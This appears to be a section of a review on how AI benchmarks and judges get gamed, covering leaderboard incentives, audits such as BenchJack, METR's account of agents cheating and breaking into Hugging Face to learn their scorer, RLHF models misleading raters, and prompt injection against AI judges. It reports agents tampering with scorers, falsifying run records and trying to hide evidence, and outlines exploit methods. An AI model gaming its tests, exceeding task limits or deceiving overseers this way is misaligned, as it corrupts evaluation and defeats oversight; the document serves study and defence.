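Suppose a developer's new model enters the leaderboard 40 points above its old one. The rating doesn't reveal where the 40 points came from, but further tests can narrow it down:

| Source of the gain | New votes on the same site | New users and questions elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Luck among many variants | disappears | disappears |
| Choosing the variant that these voters like best | remains | depends on whether other users agree |
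| Training on the site's questions | remains while visitors ask similar ones | probably shrinks |
| Real improvement | remains | remains |

An analyst can therefore detect luck from a public history of ratings, because a lucky model's rating falls as new votes come in, though a fall could also have another cause, such as a change in what visitors ask. Under all the other explanations, the rating would stay stable, so the analyst needs results from outside the leaderboard to tell them apart. An outside test can also mislead if it measures a different skill, as MMLU may have done. The analyst would need the scores of all the variants to find out how much of a gain came from choosing among them, but the site's current rules let developers keep those scores private.

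### What developers choose to work on

A leaderboard also affects which abilities developers try to improve, even when every gain is real. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt Holmström and Milgrom's model of the teacher with several tasks to this problem. A designer publishes a weight for each test item, and an AI developer then decides where to spend its effort. For a single item, the best weight is

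$$v = \frac{x\,w}{x + r\,s}$$

where $w$ is the item's value to society, $x$ is how cheaply the developer can improve on it, $s$ is the noise in the result and $r$ is the developer's aversion to risk. Take two items that are equally valuable, with $w = 1$. If the first is easy to improve and precise, with $x = 1$ and $rs = 0.25$, its weight is 0.8. If the second is hard to improve and noisy, with $x = 0.25$ and $rs = 1$, its weight is 0.2. A large weight on the second item would mostly expose the developer to the risk of an expensive training run that doesn't pay off.

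Most benchmarks weight every item equally. Haupt and colleagues used a survey of 1,500 workers to estimate which improvements on a standard collection of test items would be valuable. Few of the items involved work that people particularly wanted AI to take over or help with, and the mathematics benchmarks had especially few. For half of the items, the cheapest way to improve was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. More pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, was cheapest for only 14%. Equal weights may therefore lead developers to focus on whatever they can improve with a few more examples. The estimates come from small models, and another measure of social value could change the order.

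These weights would not prevent gaming. In the model, society values the item scores themselves, so a memorised answer counts for as much as a skill. The formula can help stop developers neglecting valuable tasks, but the designer still needs another way to check whether the scores are genuine.

According to Gordienko and colleagues, Chen and others (2026) model competition between developers as a game in which a designer sets the test and developers then invest in raising their scores, and ask whether the final ranking reflects underlying ability. Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study how a leaderboard's method of evaluating and combining results affects developers' incentives.

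Branford and Kraft argue that competition on the same benchmarks narrows the directions research can take. If so, models should grow more alike. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, ask when this should happen. They assume that each developer divides its investment among several abilities and tries to win as many comparisons as possible. Under these assumptions, developers that turn investment into ability in similar ways can end up with similar models.

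Developers with different strengths can continue to specialise in different abilities. In one of Raman and colleagues' examples, two developers compete on two equally weighted abilities, say coding and writing. The same investment gives the first developer four times as much coding ability as writing ability, and the reverse is true for the second. Each ends up investing only in its speciality. A little more spending on the speciality would then bring in just what it cost, while the first money spent on the other ability would bring in only half its cost. If the first developer could improve at writing as easily as at coding, the first money it spent on writing would bring in twice its cost, so it would invest in writing too.

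Developers with different strengths can still produce similar models. In another example, two developers use very different methods, but their models end up with almost exactly the same balance of abilities because the leaderboard rewards the same balance in both.

Raman and colleagues then looked at ratings from LM Arena and usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Developers improved more in the categories where they lagged behind competitors but kept their particular strengths. More models were close to the top, and usage became more spread out across developers. So a shared metric seems to have brought models closer in overall performance without making them interchangeable.

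This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that a common metric makes all models alike, but the leaderboard may still have had some such effect, since developers might have differed even more without it. Some of the catching up could also be chance, because a model that scored unluckily low in a category will tend to score higher next time. It isn't possible to tell from the ratings whether a developer caught up by improving or by learning what voters reward. The usage data is more independent of the votes, although people also choose models for their price or out of habit.

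Hiding the test could change these incentives. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 customer groups, and compared public benchmarks with private ones whose items and weights the developers could not see. Keeping benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the private version gave more credit for. The researchers set the market's rules, including how far the benchmarks differed from what customers needed, and they present the results as hypotheses to test.

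## AI agents exploiting the tests that score them

Developers can game a leaderboard by choosing which model to enter and what to train it on. A model working as an agent, meaning it can run commands, edit files and sometimes use the internet, can also game a test on its own while taking it. An agent repairing a program may be able to find the answer on the same computer, or interfere with the software that marks its work.

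Evidence about how AI agents exploit tests comes from audits and from records of test runs. In an audit, researchers look for ways to get a high score without doing the task. This shows what an agent could exploit, while the records show what agents did exploit. A benchmark can have a serious flaw that no agent has used, so finding the flaw doesn't prove that any published score is false.

### High scores without solving a task

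SWE-bench, one of the best-known benchmarks for coding agents, gives an agent a report of a real bug and the code that contains it. The agent submits a change to the code, and a scoring program runs tests to check whether the bug is fixed. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent could pass almost every task without fixing anything. The tests run in the same environment as the agent's change, and the scoring program accepts whatever results that environment produces. The program restores the original test files before running the tests but leaves other files the agent has added, so an agent can add a nine-line file that makes every test report a pass.

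Wang and colleagues reviewed past incidents of this kind and sorted the causes into eight classes.

| Flaw in the benchmark | What an agent could do |
|---|---|
| Agent and scorer share an environment | change the conditions under which the scoring happens |
| The answers come with the test | copy the reference solution |
| The scorer runs material from the agent | run its own commands inside the scorer |
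| An AI judge reads the answer unprotected | include instructions that sway the judge |
| The scorer matches text loosely | pass by including the expected words |
| The scoring logic has gaps | meet an easier condition than the task sets |
| The scorer accepts results the agent can alter | report its own success |
| The agent has excessive permissions | reach files or websites the task doesn't need |

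They then built BenchJack, a system that directs an AI coding agent to audit a benchmark. The agent first works out how the benchmark runs and where the scorer handles anything that a test-taker can influence. It then searches for the eight classes of flaw, writes an exploit, and runs it through the benchmark's official procedure to see what score it gets. The exploit can use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

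The researchers ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks with a total of about 8,600 tasks, covering software repair, web browsing, desktop computing and other work. It got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, it scored below 90%.

BenchJack also reported 219 separate flaws, but this count is a poor measure of how easy the benchmarks are to exploit. Most of the flaws affect either one task or every task in a benchmark. Fifty flaws that each affect one task in a benchmark of 500 would let an agent fake at most 10% of the score, while one flaw in the scorer could let it fake the whole score. On six of the ten benchmarks, the main exploit relied on a shared environment or on results that the agent could alter, and an agent can use either without knowing anything about the individual tasks.

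BenchJack could read the scorer's code before it attacked, which is close to the worst case for disclosure. A model under test doesn't usually start with that knowledge, although the code of many benchmarks is public and a model may have seen it in training or be able to look it up. The near-perfect scores therefore show how much an informed agent could gain, but not how often agents try to exploit the scorer.

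Wang and colleagues report that the developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but that the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the real fixes in the projects' recorded history. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%, or somewhat higher if it could have solved some of those tasks without looking up the fixes.

### Repairing the benchmarks

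Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack to test repairs. A second coding agent patched each benchmark against the exploit BenchJack had found, and BenchJack then attacked the patched version.

After one round of patches, almost all the original exploits failed. But BenchJack found new exploits on most of the benchmarks, and the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four. Retesting only the original exploits would therefore have overstated how well the patches worked. SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and Terminal-Bench were among the benchmarks that remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to basic design choices, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process. Patches can block particular exploits of that arrangement, but removing it requires a redesign.

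They continued with the four benchmarks on which the first patches had held up best: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder relative of SWE-bench. Within three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

The result probably doesn't extend to other benchmarks, because the researchers picked these four for responding well to the first patch. They describe the four as free of fatal design flaws, yet list a shared environment among SWE-bench Pro's main flaws, so it would have been hard to tell in advance which benchmarks could be fixed. Zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. Claude Code did both the attacking and the patching, so the attacks and patches may have missed the same flaws.

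A low exploit rate also doesn't show that the repaired test is good, because a scorer that rejected every submission would have an exploit rate of zero. The repairer has to check that correct solutions still pass.

### Tests that reject correct answers

Many tests fail this check before anyone repairs them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, an automated auditor designed to find mistakes in benchmarks themselves. It has an AI model check whether the four parts of a task (the instructions, the reference solution, the scoring script and the computing environment) agree. In one task, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used another. In a second, the instructions asked for a list of drugs written as chemical codes, but the scoring script checked for the drugs' names, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly would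 fail.

Both tasks came from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that had been through several rounds of expert review. BenchGuard found 12 defects in the set, which the benchmark's creators then confirmed. On 50 bioinformatics tasks from another benchmark, five AI models together found 20 of 24 problems that human experts had independently identified, for less than $15. BenchGuard is therefore cheap enough to run before every release. But Tu and colleagues did not measure what share of its reports were false alarms, and they still expect experts to review each report.

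OpenAI found the same kind of error in SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes honest models look worse. Wang and colleagues misreport the audit as having found tests that incorrect solutions could pass, a flaw that would make models look better than they are and give them something to exploit.

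SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems. OpenAI audited the 138 that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required a specific implementation detail, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the full set, but the engineers reviewed only problems that were hard for models. Tu and colleagues cite other studies that found SWE-bench tests accepting incorrect solutions, so the tests can both reject correct solutions and accept incorrect ones.

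OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the problems in training. It had GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description verbatim for some tasks. This shows that they had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

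Flawed tests can make such memories more useful. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter name that the description did not specify, and the model's recorded reasoning shows that it remembered the name from the software's release notes. The problem had become a test of memory, since a better programmer who had never read those notes would probably have failed.

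The test's problems and their fixes come from public code that many developers use for training. Publishing them therefore raised scores without a matching gain in skill, even if no developer tried to exploit them and no agent did anything improper during the test.

OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead. When it questioned models about that benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases of exposure, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. This is good reason to think that memory inflates scores less on SWE-bench Pro, but lower exposure doesn't prevent tampering. BenchJack got a near-perfect score on the benchmark before the repairs.

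### How often agents use a shortcut

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 2,385 test runs on 15 agent benchmarks to find out how often agents exploit the tests in practice. A case counts only if the benchmark exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the agent gets credit that overstates its ability. An agent that opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it in its submission doesn't count.

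An AI judge, GPT-5.5, looked for the three steps in each record and had to cite evidence for each step. The table shows some of the results. An asterisk marks sets of runs that the researchers selected because the runs already looked suspicious, so those percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Runs examined | Score overstated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% |
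| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified* | 106 | 21.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro* | 130 | 10.8% |
| FrontierSWE | 42 | 9.5% |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 4.5% |
| MLS-Bench Lite | 139 | 0% |

The rate for Frontier Science counts shortcuts only in runs that passed. GPT-5.5 and another model, Kimi-k2.6, made 960 attempts between them and passed in 494. The judge found a shortcut in 331 of those passing runs, or about a third of all attempts. In most of these, the agent had found the scientific paper the question came from and copied its solution.

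A scientist with the same question might also look up the answer. Doing so overstates the agent's ability here because the benchmark is meant to measure whether the agent can work out the answer by itself. Similarly, one AutoLab task asked for an efficient way to sort a list, and the agent submitted the best published design, which would probably please an employer. Whether the agent gamed the test depends on the evaluator's goal, which the agent may not know. An evaluator who wants independent work has to say so or prevent the agent from looking things up.

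On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had also labelled, the judge missed 9 of the 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine solutions. The 67% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

The judge flagged only 3 of 981 runs (0.3%) on the study's internal benchmarks. On the public benchmarks whose runs had not been preselected, it flagged 18 of 396 (4.5%), even leaving out Frontier Science and AutoLab. The gap is consistent with secrecy keeping answers off the internet, but the benchmarks also differ in subject and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of keeping them private.

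For a few cases, Shao and colleagues could also estimate how much a shortcut raised the score. They define the inflation as

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

where $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score with the shortcut and $S_{\text{intended}}$ is the score on the same task without it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In one test that the researchers set up themselves, an agent had to work out which variables cause which from data. The program that produced the data always listed causes before their effects. Using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, so $G$ was 0.621. On Frontier Science, runs that closely followed the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others 0.403, a difference of 0.447, though some of that may reflect other differences between the runs.

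The benchmark WildClawBench gave full marks to an empty submission, inflating the score by 1.00, the maximum possible, without any gaming by the agent. An analyst who saw only the score could not tell this agent from one that had solved the task or one that had tampered with the scorer.

### One model with three scores

When cheating is common, even a careful evaluator may be unable to produce a single score. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it is not how long the model can keep running. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole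 day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

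METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | |

An invented example shows how the same runs can give such different answers. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of three lengths of task:

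| Task length | Solved honestly | Cheated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 6 | 2 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls from 80% to 50% to 20% as tasks get longer, so the horizon, the task length at which the rate is 50%, is 8 hours. If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, the rates are 80%, 71% and 50%, and the horizon is 16 hours, but the last rate is based on only four attempts. If cheating counts as success, the rate stays at 80% for every length, so the evaluator has to guess how far beyond the longest task the horizon lies.

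The three methods measure different things. Counting cheating attempts as failures, METR's usual practice, gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes measures how often the model can get a pass by any means. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. All three methods depend on detection, because a cheat that METR missed would count as a success.

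METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of its rivals partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Relying on OpenAI's scores makes that conclusion less independent than one based on METR's own test would have been. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, although METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

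METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how much a model cheats, and *ImpossibleBench* found that a stricter prompt almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one set of puzzles. Two evaluators who used the same tasks and counting rule could therefore get different horizons if they worded their instructions differently.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that the agents did this mainly to learn how their test was scored.

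The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't give access to the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were instances of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

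Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent the following days looking for ways to deceive this check, which OpenAI had never installed. Some searched Hugging Face for the scorer's code or for records of earlier runs that might show how it worked.

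METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour to find out why they did so. Of these, 97 had expressed interest in the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions or records of other runs. Information about the scorer seemed to be the main motive for around 60, and solutions or records for around 30. METR used AI agents to classify the motives and did not have time to check the results closely. It also found the two motives often hard to separate, since another agent's record could reveal both a solution and how the scorer had treated it.

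The agents were wrong about the rule, as in Ghalme and colleagues' model of hidden rules, but this case of disclosure is unusual because their mistake came from a published description. OpenAI used a simpler scorer than the agents expected from the paper. If they had known the real rule, many would probably have submitted false flags at once. That would have ruined the test scores, but it would also have removed the agents' main reason for attacking another company.

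Agents also had no obvious way to get credit for saying they couldn't complete their task. An option to ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating in *ImpossibleBench*, but no one has tested whether such an option would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

METR had unusually detailed evidence. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' runs, including their written reasoning, as well as the messages on the board. But the records were so long that AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. METR caught these agents making errors and could not rule out that they had also misled it. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, this did not affect anything important to its conclusions.

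The agents had also learned to tamper with the records. In about 7% of the runs METR examined, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases METR found were small trials and easy to spot. If agents did this on a larger scale, evaluators could no longer use a run's record to tell whether its score was genuine.

### Goals of their own, or training that rewarded scores

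The agents' behaviour has at least two possible explanations. Training may have rewarded them for passing tests, so they learned to pass by whatever means worked and kept doing it where nobody wanted them to. Or they may have broader goals, such as gaining access and influence, and the test was only an opportunity to pursue them.

Much of what METR found fits the explanation from training. The agents organised most of their work around the scorer. When they planned to falsify records, they said it was to fool the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide anything from people. Their written reasoning also described the cheating openly, with little effort to disguise it. OpenAI tries not to base rewards on that reasoning, and METR suggests that the agents may therefore have learned not to worry about a scorer reading it. An agent that wanted to conceal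 a plan from its developers would have had good reason to disguise its reasoning more carefully.

Other behaviour is harder to explain as an attempt to score well. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the other agents. One gave up a very large remaining budget to do this, but it had already concluded that its own chances were close to zero. Another cancelled a similar experiment because it might have made the agent fail. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had included working with other agents in some cases, so training could also have produced a habit of cooperation, although METR did not investigate this.

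The agents knew they were doing something wrong and mostly did it anyway. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. A few held back, such as one that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, but none tried to alert a human. This behavior could happen under either explanation.

The two explanations also overlap, since training that rewards scores could give an agent a lasting goal of getting high scores. Both would count as adversarial Goodhart, but they predict different behavior when an agent has no score to gain. An evaluator could test this by giving agents the same opportunities to break in on a task they have already passed or one that nobody scores. If the agents stop breaking in, they were probably after the score, but if they go on collecting passwords and access, the explanation from training on scores becomes much weaker.

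Convincing the agents that there is no scorer is difficult. The agents in July believed in a check that didn't exist, and METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about how its test environment worked. An agent that suspects a hidden test might behave well because it expects a reward.

A developer could also compare two versions of a model, one trained on tasks with exploitable scorers and the other on the same tasks after a repair like BenchJack's. If only the first version cheated on new tasks, the rewards in training would be the likely cause. This comparison would be more convincing than anything an outsider can learn from a finished model, but only someone who controls the training can run it. In the July investigation, OpenAI and METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour.

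If later models appear to cheat much less, they may have become more honest or better at avoiding detection. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. But there are already signs of concealment. In incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, and Wang and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that a version of its Mythos model deleted an exploit after using it. METR says that an ordinary test before release can't establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

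## Human raters and AI judges as targets of gaming

An agent needs a flaw in the code to cheat a scoring program, but when the metric is a judgement of its work, it can also raise its score by influencing the judge. The judge may be a person who rates a chatbot's answers or an AI judge, a model that developers use because it's faster and cheaper. In either case, the goal is usually a correct or useful answer, but the metric is whether the judge approves of it.

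### Models that learn to convince people

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to approve of confident but wrong answers, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and training favours them.

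*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports an early controlled test of such gaming with human raters. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Raters earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

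The reading model had two versions, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
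|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The raters' error rate of 58.5% was worse than the 50% they would have got by tossing a coin.

After RLHF, the reading model was better at inventing convincing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read and that could pass all of a rater's tests and still be wrong. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test its rater wrote. The programming model was able to fool raters without having seen their tests during training, because it had learned from an automatic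 reward modeled on their habits.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They found that the training code for the reading task cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it couldn't determine whether an answer was correct. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators often lack information too.

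Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with the full stories, a newer model and prompts that asked it to reason step by step. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore account for part of the difference. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings or retrain the programming model, which had seen shortened descriptions for about a third of its problems.

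Their criticism doesn't undermine the finding that raters approved more wrong answers after RLHF. But it suggests that the reading-comprehension model learned to persuade because its training gave it little opportunity to improve its answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can misjudge a model trained this way, but weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces a model that misleads them.

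Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a shopping assistant that did have the information it needed to be honest. It could see the features and prices of three products, while customers had to ask about them. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution and none of the three had it, but the assistant claimed that two did. One version of the assistant learned from customers' ratings straight after the conversation. The other learned from ratings that customers gave after finding out whether the purchase met their needs. Two hundred people then tried the assistants:

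| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An evaluator who looked only at the immediate ratings would have thought the two assistants equally good. The later rating works like a held-out test, because nothing the assistant says can change the television's resolution. The training ratings came from an AI model playing the customers, so the study doesn't show what the assistant would have learned from real customers' ratings. But the assistant did mislead the real people who tried it.

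Checking each statement wouldn't always expose this kind of gaming. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which measures benefit to users in the same way, finds that paltering, or misleading people with technically true statements, did nearly twice as much harm after RLHF. Some kinds of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, also appear to grow stronger after RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that the studies documenting sycophancy haven't identified its cause.

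Raters can't solve the problem just by distrusting persuasive answers. In a quiz experiment described in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), paid human persuaders who argued for wrong answers lowered quiz-takers' accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, to 62.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered it further, but it also raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when arguing for right answers, so a quiz-taker who ignored it would have lost that help.

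### How one model grades another

An AI judge usually receives a prompt containing the question, one or two answers, grading instructions, and sometimes a correct answer for reference. It returns a score or picks the better answer. The judge receives all of this as one piece of text, so it has to work out which parts are the evaluator's instructions and which are the answers to grade. An agent can exploit the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, or put instructions to the judge in its answer.

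Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested recent judges for both weaknesses. Four were ordinary language models, and 14 were cheaper "decision models" that return probabilities without writing text. When the worse answer was more elaborate, GPT-5.6 without extended reasoning lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy, and the decision models lost 12.9 to 33.1 points.

Swapping the order of the answers also changed 7.7–12.9% of the verdicts of the strongest decision models and 38.6% of those of a small one. An evaluator can largely correct for this by asking in both orders and averaging the results. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

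*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures 12 biases in LLM judges. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the susceptibility rate averaged about 10% and ranged from 1.7% to 22.1% depending on the bias. A judge can therefore be fairly accurate overall and still have a particular weakness that an agent can exploit.

### A constant answer that beat real models

In the best-known demonstration, a program gave the same answer to every question. Zheng, Pang and colleagues described it in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024). They submitted it to AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where a version of GPT-4 compared models' answers to 805 requests with those of a reference model. An answer that asked the judge for a high mark won less than 1% of comparisons. The researchers then wrote an answer that imitated the layout of the judge's form, which confused the judge about what it was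 comparing. After they refined this answer by automatic search, it won 86.5% of comparisons under the benchmark's adjusted score, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model.

The adjustment was meant to stop models from winning by writing long answers, but it made another kind of gaming more effective. It raised the win rate of the constant answer, which was short and had won only 76.9% before the adjustment.

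Zheng and colleagues assumed that a cheater could not see the benchmark's requests, so they refined their answer on a different, public set. Keeping the requests secret gave little protection because the answer exploited the judge and its prompt template, which were the same for every request.

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, showed that a cheater might not need access to the judge. They searched for short phrases that raised the scores a small model gave to any text, then added them to texts that other models graded. The phrases could make larger models, including ChatGPT, give the maximum score regardless of the text's quality. They were much less effective when the judge compared two texts than when it scored one. A simple check for improbable wording caught some of them.

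### Later judges and their defences

The judges in those experiments are now old, and newer ones resist many of the same tricks. But in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a weakness that took no ingenuity to exploit. They were training a model on reasoning problems and using an AI judge to compare its answers to reference solutions. The model stopped solving the problems and wrote only empty openings, such as an announcement that a solution would follow, and the judge kept marking them as correct.

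They then tested ten empty responses, some just a single punctuation mark, on a range of judges. The table shows how often each judge accepted them as correct on one set of questions from several subjects.

| Judge | Average of the ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
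| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Retrained 7B judge | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) summarises this work as finding rates as high as 80–90% across many models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4. The commercial models did far better than that, at least on this set.

Zhao and colleagues built the retrained judge by adding 20,000 empty openings, all labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. They left the ten test responses out of the training data, so the judge had learned more than a list of forbidden phrases. It also agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers. But a larger judge with the same training still accepted one response 5.1% of the time on another set of questions.

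Other defences were less reliable. Asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote of several verdicts, sometimes made the problem worse. Removing the question from the judge's form helped considerably, possibly because a judge that sees the question is more likely to solve it and mistake its own solution for the one it's grading.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compares 15 attacks and eight defences on ten judge models, and finds that no model family resisted every attack. The standard attacks had limited success against PAI-Judge, a deployed judging system, although other attacks might work better.

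Subramanian's more recent test added a note to the evaluator at the end of an incorrect answer. The note reversed 0.4% of the correct verdicts from Claude Opus 5.5, 2.3% of those from GPT-5.6 without extended reasoning, and 77.3% of those from Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. Five of the decision models changed at most 4.7% of their correct verdicts, and the other nine changed between 16.7% and 49.0%. Mercury-Decide was the most vulnerable decision model, but it was also the most accurate one on one of the two benchmarks used for the attack. Someone who chose a judge by accuracy alone could therefore pick one that is easy to manipulate.

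Replacing the direct comparison with a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each answer made eight of the nine vulnerable models more resistant. These rates apply to notes that Subramanian wrote, and an attacker who could refine a note by testing it repeatedly on the judge might do better.

### Why secret criteria give little protection

A widely used AI judge is partly a published metric even if the evaluator publishes nothing, because the people being judged can query the same model. Suppose an employer uses GPT-5.6 to grade applicants' essays and keeps the marking criteria secret. An applicant can ask the same model to grade several drafts under a few plausible sets of criteria, then submit the draft that does best under all of them. The applicant learns what the model tends to reward without learning the employer's criteria.

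The benchmark organisers in Blum and Hardt's model could limit gaming by giving participants less feedback. That protection is much weaker here, because the applicant can get feedback from a copy of the judge without the employer knowing.

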